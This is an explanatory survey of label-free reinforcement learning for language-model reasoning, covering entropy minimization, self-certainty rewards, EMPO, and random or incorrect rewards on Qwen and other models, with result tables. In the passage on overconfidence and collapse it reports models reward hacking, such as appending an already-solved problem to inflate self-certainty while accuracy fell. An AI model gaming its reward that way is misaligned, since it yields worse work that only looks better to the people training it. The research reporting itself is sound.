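Token entropy counts uncertainty about wording as well as about mathematics. A model that could write either "so" or "therefore" has high entropy at that word even if the choice makes no difference to the answer. Semantic entropy leaves wording out. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, estimate it by sampling $G$ responses to a question $x$ and grouping them into clusters $c_1, c_2, \dots$ whose final answers mean the same thing. Each cluster's share of the responses stands in for its probability:

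$$p(c_j \mid x) \approx \frac{|c_j|}{G}, \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{j} p(c_j \mid x)\log p(c_j \mid x)$$

If the answer is 12 in four of seven responses, 7 in two and 5 in one, the semantic entropy is 0.96. It would be 0 if all seven answers were the same and 1.95 if all were different.

A model can have low average token entropy but high semantic entropy. For example, it may choose a method in its first few words and write the rest with near certainty, then choose a different method and reach a different answer on the next attempt.

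### What happens to a 60/40 choice

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that the model gives A with probability $p = 0.6$ and B with probability 0.4. The entropy of its answer, and the slope of that entropy, are

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dH}{dp} = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When a model gives answer A probability $p = 0.6$ and answer B probability 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats and its slope with respect to $p$ is −0.41, so raising $p$ lowers the entropy. The slope gets steeper as $p$ grows. Entropy falls to 0.33 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.99$, and training that follows the slope ends with certainty in A. The entropy formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 100% if A is right and falls from 40% to 0% if B is right.

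Suppose the model has the same 60/40 split on each of 100 questions. If the favoured answer is right on 70 of them, accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If it is right on only 30, accuracy falls from 46% to 30%. Accuracy starts as the average probability of the right answer, and full minimization changes it to the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right. Any gain therefore depends on the model's confidence tracking correctness.

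Lowering token entropy may not lead to the model's most common answer. Suppose the model starts with one of three methods, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely method leads to the answer 12, and the other two lead to 7. The model answers 7 in 60% of its attempts, so a majority vote or a semantic-entropy reward favours 7. But lowering the entropy of the choice of method favours the most likely method, and so the answer 12.

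### Ways of training on confidence

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models to lower token entropy in two ways. In the fine-tuning version, the model writes one response to each unlabelled question, and its weights are adjusted directly to lower the entropy at every token. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes four responses, and each earns a reward of minus its total token entropy. Each additional token can only add to the total, so this reward favours short responses. A variant uses the log probability of the whole response instead. Fine-tuning makes the model more confident in whatever it wrote, while reinforcement learning also selects the more confident of several responses.

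*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the entropy over the tokens and uses the negative of this average as the reward in GRPO. Averaging removes the advantage of short responses, but a model can then raise its reward by adding text that is easy to predict.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, also use GRPO and average over tokens, but they replace entropy with a measure called self-certainty. Their method, INTUITOR, rewards a response of $T$ tokens by

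$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}}\log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Self-certainty is the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's next-token distribution and one in which all tokens are equally likely. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so unlikely tokens barely count, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends largely on how improbable the model makes the thousands of tokens it will not write. With a vocabulary of two tokens, moving from 60/40 to 99/1 lowers entropy from 0.67 to 0.06 and raises self-certainty from 0.02 to 1.61. Entropy cannot go below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit.

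Zhang and colleagues' method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), is closer to majority voting. Each response receives a reward equal to the share of responses that gave the same answer. In the example with seven responses, the four that answer 12 get 4/7 each, the two that answer 7 get 2/7 each, and the one that answers 5 gets 1/7. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are +0.84 for 12, −0.84 for 7 and −1.67 for 5. A majority vote would give both losing answers the same penalty. EMPO also skips questions with very high semantic entropy, where the answers are unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, where more training risks overconfidence.

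*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs the least training of these methods. Like Agarwal and colleagues' fine-tuning version, it lowers token entropy directly, but it uses a single question and only ten steps.

The table compares each method's accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy from training on true answers. The five-benchmark average covers problems from MATH, AMC, AIME 2024, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

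| Method | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After | With true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five-benchmark average | 24.9 | 40.2 | 42.1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, token-entropy reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five-benchmark average | 24.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five-benchmark average | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
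| Gao and colleagues, one question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 53.0 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, INTUITOR | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, average entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.3 | not tested |

Training these Qwen models with confidence rewards gives scores within 2.4 points of training with true answers, or slightly higher. The starting scores vary more than that between papers. On MATH problems alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 43.8% in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, 53.0% in Gao and colleagues' tests and 64.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt because the base model did better with it. The conference abstract of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* raises the five-benchmark starting score again, from 30.7% to 33.7%, and the final score to 51.6%.

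### Lowering entropy without changing the model

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a version that involves no training. It intervenes each time the model is about to write a token.

1. The model computes a score $z_j$, called a logit, for every token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns these scores into probabilities.
2. A program treats the scores as adjustable numbers and takes 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower

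$$\max\big(H(\sigma(z)),\ \delta\big)$$

3. The program samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the process repeats.

The floor $\delta$, which worked best between 0.1 and 0.5, stops the adjustment before the model always writes its likeliest token. The direction of each gradient step is

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

A token's score therefore rises if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and falls if it is below. The most likely token always stays the most likely. Very rare tokens hardly move because $p_j$ is close to zero, while tokens with moderate probability fall the most, so a large step can push one of them below a rarer token. A simpler method, adaptive temperature, keeps the tokens in order by dividing all scores by the same number, chosen so that the entropy reaches a target. If the target is half the original entropy, a 60/40 choice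 becomes roughly 90/10.

Agarwal and colleagues tested both on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The scores are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Always the likeliest token | Adaptive temperature | Logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
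| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

Logit adjustment added 1.5 to 2.2 points over ordinary sampling, and adaptive temperature beat logit adjustment on two of the three models. These differences are small enough to need caution, since AMC has only 83 problems in this setup and its sampling error alone can move the five-benchmark average by about a point. Still, both methods improved all three models. On UGPhysics, a set of university physics problems, logit adjustment added 2.9 to 4.5 points.

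The result that drew the most attention was on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Logit adjustment raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6% to 10.7% on full problems, ahead of GPT-4o at 9.2% and behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 12.3%. These scores are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test had 65 problems. If so, logit adjustment raised the number Qwen solved from three to seven, and GPT-4o solved six. On the easier subproblems, Qwen reached only 27.1%, against 35.4% for GPT-4o. All of these models are old by 2026 standards.

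This is the clearest case of elicitation among the confidence methods. The weights stay frozen and the softmax gives every token some probability, so the unadjusted model could have written any solution the adjusted one writes. The adjustment only makes some solutions more likely.

Its gains are far smaller than the 15 to 18 points that Agarwal and colleagues got from training, but they started from a base model. Training on entropy raised that model's average to 42.9%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba built with labelled data, averages 44.2% on the same benchmarks with ordinary sampling. The training seems to have recovered much of what instruction tuning provides, leaving less to gain in models that were already instruction-tuned.

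Agarwal and colleagues' three entropy-training methods moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from an average of 19.6% to at most 20.5%, a smaller gain than either steering adjustment achieved with frozen weights. Training on true answers with RLOO raised the average to 25.6%, so the model could have improved more than it did with the entropy reward.

### Base models that start near zero

The largest gains in this literature come from models that could barely answer in the test format before training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500, where training with true answers reached 56.0%. Before training, the model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. When the researchers tested it on MMLU-Pro with that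 benchmark's own prompt format, its accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%. The benchmarks test different things, but a model that answers 30% of questions correctly in one format and almost none in another mostly has a problem with the format.

Their 3B model, which handled chat prompts from the start, gained 6.8 points on MATH-500. Training on mathematics alone also raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with true answers lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to a reward that covers every token of the response and so affects how the model reasons, not only its final answer. In their samples, the model began writing out its reasoning before the code. This may have brought out programming ability the model already had, and the experiment doesn't distinguish that from new ability.

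Worked examples in the prompt provide a direct test of what the starting model could do. Zhang and colleagues compared EMPO with the untrained model given five solved questions before each test question. On MMLU-Pro, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five examples | EMPO | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
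| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

Five solved examples improved the 3B model slightly more than EMPO training did. For the 7B model, they account for 14.7 of the 18.0 points that EMPO gained. The examples are external grounding, but five can hardly teach a model business, chemistry and law, so they must have drawn out knowledge that it already had. On the 14B model, EMPO beat the examples by 7.4 points, which leaves more room for another explanation.

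Zhang and colleagues also measured pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva Math and a set of olympiad-level problems. The models trained with EMPO or with true answers solved more questions than the base model when given few attempts per question, but the base model caught up and sometimes overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training make the model reach existing solutions more efficiently but do not create "fundamentally new reasoning skills".

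To check whether their gains went beyond formatting, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models on each of five benchmarks, once with the entropy reward and once with a reward for putting the answer in the required format. The entropy reward did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entropy reward raised MATH-500 accuracy from 76.2% to 82.3%, while the format reward raised it to 77.4%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, however, the entropy reward gained 4.8 points and the format reward gained 3.9. Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the unlabelled test questions, as in test-time reinforcement learning.

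They also ran a random-reward control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the model started at 50.2% and reached 52.8% with random rewards, 55.5% with self-certainty, 55.9% with majority voting and 57.7% with entropy. Rewarding confidence therefore helped more than rewarding at random, at least on this model. Entropy's lead over self-certainty and majority voting depends on AIME, where it amounts to two or three problems out of 30. Without AIME, majority voting is marginally ahead.

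### When confidence tracks correctness

All these methods assume that a model is more often right when it is confident. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, turn this into a precise condition. Stop a response after each stretch of reasoning $k$ and look at the answers the model would give from that point. Let $\delta_k$ be the fall in the entropy of those answers since the previous stop, and let $\Delta_k^{\star}$ be the logarithm of the right answer's probability now divided by its probability before. The condition is

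$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_k^{\star} \mid \delta_k > 0\big] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

The condition is that steps that make the model surer must, on average, also make the right answer more likely. The 60/40 example violates it when B is the right answer, because entropy falls while B becomes less likely. They prove that lower entropy does not guarantee a more probable right answer, and that pretraining can teach a model which answers usually follow which reasoning without teaching it whether either is correct.

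Checking the condition at every step would cost too much computation, so they used a correlation. For each response, they tracked the entropy of the answer and the surprisal of the right answer (minus the logarithm of its probability). A positive correlation means that the right answer becomes more probable as uncertainty falls. A negative one means that it becomes less probable as the model grows surer. They tested sixteen open models, including these four pairs, on GSM8K and on the algebra problems of MATH:

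| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |

On GSM8K, the two Qwen base models have strongly positive correlations, and the Llama and Gemma base models have negative ones. On the harder MATH problems, six of the seven base models tested have negative correlations. Instruction tuning raised the correlation for every pair of base and instruction-tuned models. In a controlled experiment, the correlation also rose while a model was being fine-tuned on labelled examples.

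A confidence reward uses no labels, but it works only if the model's confidence already correlates with correctness, and in these experiments supervised training strengthened that correlation. Labels used in earlier training may therefore partly explain why the later reward doesn't need them. The Qwen base models are a partial exception, since their confidence correlated with correctness on easy problems before any instruction tuning.

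The pattern in the base models fits some of the training results. One-shot entropy minimization raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over six benchmarks only from 32.0% to 33.1%, and lowered its MATH-500 score from 49.0% to 42.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 29.2% to 51.1%. But the correlation predicts other results poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a clearly positive correlation on both data sets, yet Agarwal and colleagues' entropy training hardly improved it. One reason may be that the correlation describes how a single response unfolds, while reinforcement learning compares whole responses.

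Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that the values on MATH are negative because the problems exceed the models' abilities. This explanation also seems incomplete, because a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which specializes in this kind of reasoning, has a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH, the lowest of all sixteen models.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that entropy in the last part of a response correlated with accuracy much better than entropy in the first part. Entropy over the tokens of the final answer correlated poorly. A likely reason is that the model is copying a result it has just derived, so it writes the answer with near certainty whether or not the derivation was sound.

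Outside mathematics, the assumption can fail. Agarwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task in which the model reads statements about one person's values and predicts how that person would respond to a new situation. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after each of the three entropy-training methods. The researchers suggest that pretraining gives the model coarse ideas about what people value, and that more confidence in those ideas doesn't help it predict one person's responses. On coding problems, their fine-tuning version of entropy minimization raised accuracy by 2.2 points on LeetCode but lowered it by 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench, which regularly adds new problems.

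### Overconfidence and collapse

Even if confidence is informative at first, more training can make it unreliable. Across 16 random seeds, Gao and colleagues found that average accuracy peaked at about step 10 and then declined, while entropy kept falling. They call this overconfidence and conclude that entropy minimization reshapes the model's distribution but is not a way of learning.

Their main results also depend on choices that used correct answers. They sampled the model repeatedly and picked a training question that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which requires an answer key. Their example question, about wind pressure on a sail, has a listed answer of 12.8 miles per hour, although the arithmetic gives 12.7. They report peak performance and chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 for the final results because runs at that setting varied more and so reached higher peaks. With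 identical settings, the average score could differ by a factor of two between seeds. The ten-step gain of 25.8 points on MATH-500 is therefore closer to a best case than to what one run would produce.

The 2026 conference version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, adds a stronger test, using a seven-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated text. The paper still reports substantial gains, so leaked test questions can't be the only source of the effect.

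The one-shot method lowered the accuracy of models that had already been post-trained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 50.3% to 49.8% on the six-benchmark average, and a model trained by reinforcement learning with true answers fell from 49.3% to 44.5%. Entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily lowered accuracy, while the reverse order improved the model.

Reinforcement learning on confidence can fail in its own way. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of scoring self-certainty, one using the model being trained and the other using a frozen copy of the starting model. With the frozen copy, the model learned near step 100 to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict and raised the average self-certainty, so responses grew sharply longer while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the model being trained was used for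 scoring.

This is the reverse of what Shafayat and colleagues found for majority votes, where freezing the pseudo-labels prevented collapse. The difference is probably that a frozen judge scores any text it receives, so the model can search for text that scores well, while a frozen label names one answer per question no matter how much text the model adds. The updated judge held up in Zhao and colleagues' runs, but those runs were fairly short and used a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also found that training directly on self-certainty as a loss, without reinforcement learning, led to reward hacking and collapse.

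The groups disagree about whether entropy is a safe reward. Zhao and colleagues report that entropy and random rewards caused catastrophic collapse in their setup, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues found entropy stable and slightly better than self-certainty. Their settings were quite different. Zhao and colleagues' default learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was thirty times that of Prabhudesai and colleagues, and larger updates would bring on overconfidence sooner. This explanation for the disagreement is a guess, because neither group ran the other's settings in full.

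Raising entropy can also improve a model, which complicates the idea that lower entropy causes the gains. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* follows up an earlier finding that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to increase entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved its MATH-500 score by 27.4%. If the same family of models improves when entropy goes up and when it goes down, part of the gain must come from something both kinds of training do, such as moving a base model away from responses that never finish. GRPO's clipping may make the cause harder to identify by lowering entropy even when rewards are random, and lower entropy alone does not guarantee higher accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that entropy maximization eventually destroys the model, so the two kinds of training may share only their early gains.

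## Random, incorrect and format-only rewards on Qwen and other models

Majority-vote and confidence rewards can help because a model's answers are often correct when they agree with each other or when the model is confident in them. Shao and colleagues tested what happens as that connection weakens by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, ranging from a check against the true answer to a coin flip. They then repeated the experiment on other models.

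### Five rewards for the same training

The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps and took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met the run's condition and 0 otherwise. The five conditions were:

- True answers: the final answer matches the reference answer.
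- Majority vote: the final answer matches the one that the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts. Unlike in TTRL, these labels stay fixed, and the training questions are not the test questions.
- Format: the response contains at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that Qwen's default prompt requests for the final answer. Any content in the box will do.
- Random: a simulated coin comes up heads, with probability $\gamma = 0.5$.
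- Incorrect labels: the final answer matches the starting model's most frequent answer, on questions where that answer is wrong.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in percent. The starting score is 49.4%, which critics of Shao and colleagues say is about 15 points too low.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Gain over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 |
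| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues repeat the gains for random rewards and true answers in the abstract of their 2026 revision. The first three rewards had produced their full gains by step 150. Random rewards were slower, and the format reward lost about eight points in the second half of training, so which of these two ranks higher depends on when training stops. This is also why published figures differ. An earlier draft reported gains after 150 steps, and *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects essay by co-author Nathan Lambert, lists 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for random rewards.

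The format reward probably faded because a model can satisfy it completely. Once all 16 responses to a question contain a box, they earn the same reward and the question no longer affects the weights. The reward also stays at its maximum even if the reasoning above the box gets worse. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), however, reports significant gains from combining a format reward with one for response length, again without using correct answers. These gains persist with GRPO's clipping switched off.

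The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with all five rewards, but random rewards took more than 100 steps to have an effect and added only 4.9 points on AMC.

The coin's bias hardly mattered. With $\gamma$ set to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B wandered for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points, and only the speed differed. With $\gamma = 0$ all rewards are equal, and the model stayed as it was. The result for $\gamma = 0.001$ is the strangest. The chance that at least one of 16 responses earns a 1 is

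$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

so on average only one of the 64 questions in a round produces any update. On that question, one response picked by lot gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26. Training on that little, and with that little sense to it, brought roughly the same gain as a fair coin.

### Old and new competition problems

On AIME 2024, the format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.3 points, and incorrect labels and random rewards each raised it by 10.2. These gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, where only rewards based on correct answers kept a clear lead.

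Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 problems are less like what Qwen saw in pretraining, so rewards that only bring out existing knowledge help less. This fits elicitation, but makes it less likely that training merely taught the model to finish its work and box the answer. Those habits should have helped about as much on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one, which has the same format and is meant for the same students. Part of the 2024 gain therefore seems to have depended on familiarity with those problems or similar ones. *Reasoning or Memorization* also supports this, since its random and incorrect-label rewards gave the model little or unstable gain on newly generated arithmetic.

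The evidence from AIME is weak, though, because a 10-point gain is only three problems, and repeated attempts do not remove the element of luck in which problems are on the exam.

### What happened on Llama and OLMo

The eight further models had no special mathematical pretraining. They were Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and OLMo2-7B with and without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Shao and colleagues kept the setup and the five rewards the same. These are the rewards that clearly raised accuracy in each group:

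| Models | Rewards with clear gains |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.5B | All five |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5B | All except random |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | True answers and majority vote |
| OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT | True answers only |

On the remaining Llama models, the format, incorrect-label and random rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it. Random rewards clearly raised accuracy only in the two models that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. Even Alibaba's general-purpose models of the same generation, Qwen2.5, made such gains only with a reward that depended in some way on the response.

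Formatting alone can't account for this pattern. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500, so it had plenty of room to gain from tidier answers, yet rewarding format barely raised its score, while rewarding correct answers did raise it. Smaller models also gained less from random rewards, which Shao and colleagues attribute to those models retaining less from pretraining. This is a conjecture, but a later experiment broadly supports it. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed, so the difference must come from the starting model.

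Other groups have since found the same split between Qwen and other models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that incorrect rewards lifted the newer Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced the gain from random rewards on Qwen, but only with the narrow set of prompts that Shao and colleagues had used. On OLMo models, random rewards with a broad mix of prompts increased entropy and began to erase what the models had learned. A narrow set made the OLMo models more confident in the responses they already favoured, which harmed OLMo 3's performance on GSM8K. The paper's explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already does on them, which helps where its habits are good and harms where they are bad. Most post-training uses broader data,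 which limits how far the Qwen result applies in practice.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, which developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, showed minimal improvement with nearly all rewards. The two Qwen models barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had already produced the available gains. Random rewards might therefore not improve a finished model from 2026, though nobody has published such a test on the strongest systems.

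### Rerunning two other methods

The same doubt applies to methods that other groups had tested mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues reran two of them, TTRL and one-example training, on all ten models. They ran TTRL with its published code and settings. In one-example training, the model repeatedly practises a single question with its true answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one-example training had raised MATH-500 accuracy by 26.0 points, 3.1 fewer than training on the full set of true answers.

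Both methods worked consistently on the Qwen models but often brought no gain on the others. These results are less favorable to TTRL than those of Zuo and colleagues, who found that the non-Qwen models they tested improved on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. Shao and colleagues lacked the computing power to search extensively for settings that suited the new models. In the one-example runs, they gave every model the same question, although the method's inventors had noted that different models may need different ones. They also left out a term that encourages varied responses. These choices mattered even within the Qwen family, where their Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the inventors' checkpoint of that model scores 71.2%. The reruns show that these methods do not transfer without adjustment, but not whether they would work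 with it.

### Working in Python without running it

Shao and colleagues found a behavior in Qwen2.5-Math's responses that may explain why it differs from the other model families. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. They call this code reasoning and detect it by searching each response for the word "python".

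One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program using the distance formula, gave its output as 10.816653826391969 as if it had run the program, and then gave the correct simplified answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. It had predicted the decimal token by token without running any code, and the result is correct to 15 significant figures. Interconnects reports that OpenAI's o3, working without code, gets such a number right to about eight decimal places, and that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model goes wrong at the fourth.

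Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, but it stopped using code when they retold a question with a different story. The researchers conjecture that the model's pretraining text contained many solutions that used code, which would explain both its skill with code and why that skill depends on familiar wording. Alibaba has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check this.

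Responses with code were correct much more often than responses without it, but only in the Qwen2.5-Math models. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent before training. For the last column, the researchers forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Overall | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall, Python sentence forced |
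|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 0 | – | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | – | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | 36.8 | 8.2 |

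Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in almost all their responses, and did worse when they used it than when they didn't. The comparison is shaky for OLMo2-7B-SFT because only ten of its 500 responses (2%) had no code.

The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that contained code rose to around 90% within 15 training steps under every reward except the random one. Random rewards raised it more gradually, to as much as 95.6%. When the reward was based on true answers, the share rose just as sharply, then fell as the accuracy of the model's plain-language reasoning improved.

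Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used code before training and at step 150. Questions where the model switched from plain language to code account for very different shares of the gain depending on the reward. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and accuracies.

| Reward | Responses with code at step 150 (of 500) | Questions that switched to code | Accuracy on these, before → after | Share of the net gain |
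|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 237 | 72 | 27.8 → 77.8 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 362 | 119 | 23.5 → 80.7 | 50% |
| Incorrect labels | 430 | 129 | 22.5 → 77.5 | 59% |
| Format | 466 | 152 | 23.7 → 78.3 | 75% |
| Random | 410 | 142 | 23.9 → 69.0 | 82% |

The less a reward has to do with correctness, the more of its gain comes from this change of habit. When the reward used true answers, the largest part of the gain came from 103 questions that the model worked in plain language both before and after training, where accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. Shao and colleagues read this as a sign that the model learns something real from good labels. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because plain-language working can also improve when the model finishes more of its answers and repeats itself less.

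Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved mainly by switching from code to natural language. Averaged over the rewards that changed how it solved problems, 93.9% of its gain came from questions on which it made this switch.

### Does code reasoning cause the gains?

Code could correlate with correct answers without helping to produce them. The model may write programs mainly for questions that are easy to compute, and responses with code may be less likely to end in a loop. To test whether code helps, Shao and colleagues deliberately raised and lowered the amount of code.

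Forcing the Python sentence, with no training, raised accuracy by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In another experiment, a response earned a reward only if it contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the forced sentence. Other models improved little under this reward.

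For the opposite test, they rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good evidence that the reward had worked through code. Incorrect labels still produced the same gain on MATH-500, but somewhat smaller gains on AMC and AIME. Correct labels also still produced gains. On OLMo2-7B-SFT, whose code was poor, banning Python turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with incorrect labels.

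These experiments establish that more code raises the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores. They don't establish that it is the whole reason for the gain from random rewards, and the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose that accuracy stays at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, while the share of responses with code rises from 65% to 95.6%. Overall accuracy then becomes

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

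which is a gain of about 10 points. Random rewards gained 21.4. Either the questions that switched were unusually well suited to code, or training improved something else as well.

Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its responses, so by the same arithmetic, going to 100% should have lowered its score by less than two points, but the score fell by 19.4. The forced opening sentence evidently changes more about a response than whether it contains code, and this must be true of the Qwen2.5-Math models as well.

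Training may also improve scores by reducing repetition. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama 3 or OLMo2 models do, and their responses with code often avoid the problem. Shao and colleagues tried a reward of 0 for any response in which some string occurs more than ten times and 1 for all others. It improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but had little or no effect on other models or harmed them. Since a response that loops never reaches an answer, less repetition could account for part of the apparent effect of code. Unrelated filler text used as a prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points, more than the Python sentence did, which also suggests that code is only one of several ways to improve its performance.

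The published bans on Python code cover the format, incorrect-label and true-answer rewards, so the only evidence for code's role under random rewards is the correlation and the 142 questions that switched. A ban could hardly settle the question, because a coin flip combined with "no Python" depends on what the model wrote and is no longer a random reward.

In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues describe code reasoning as a case study of a habit learned in pretraining, and they attribute its increased use under random rewards to a bias in GRPO's clipping rule.

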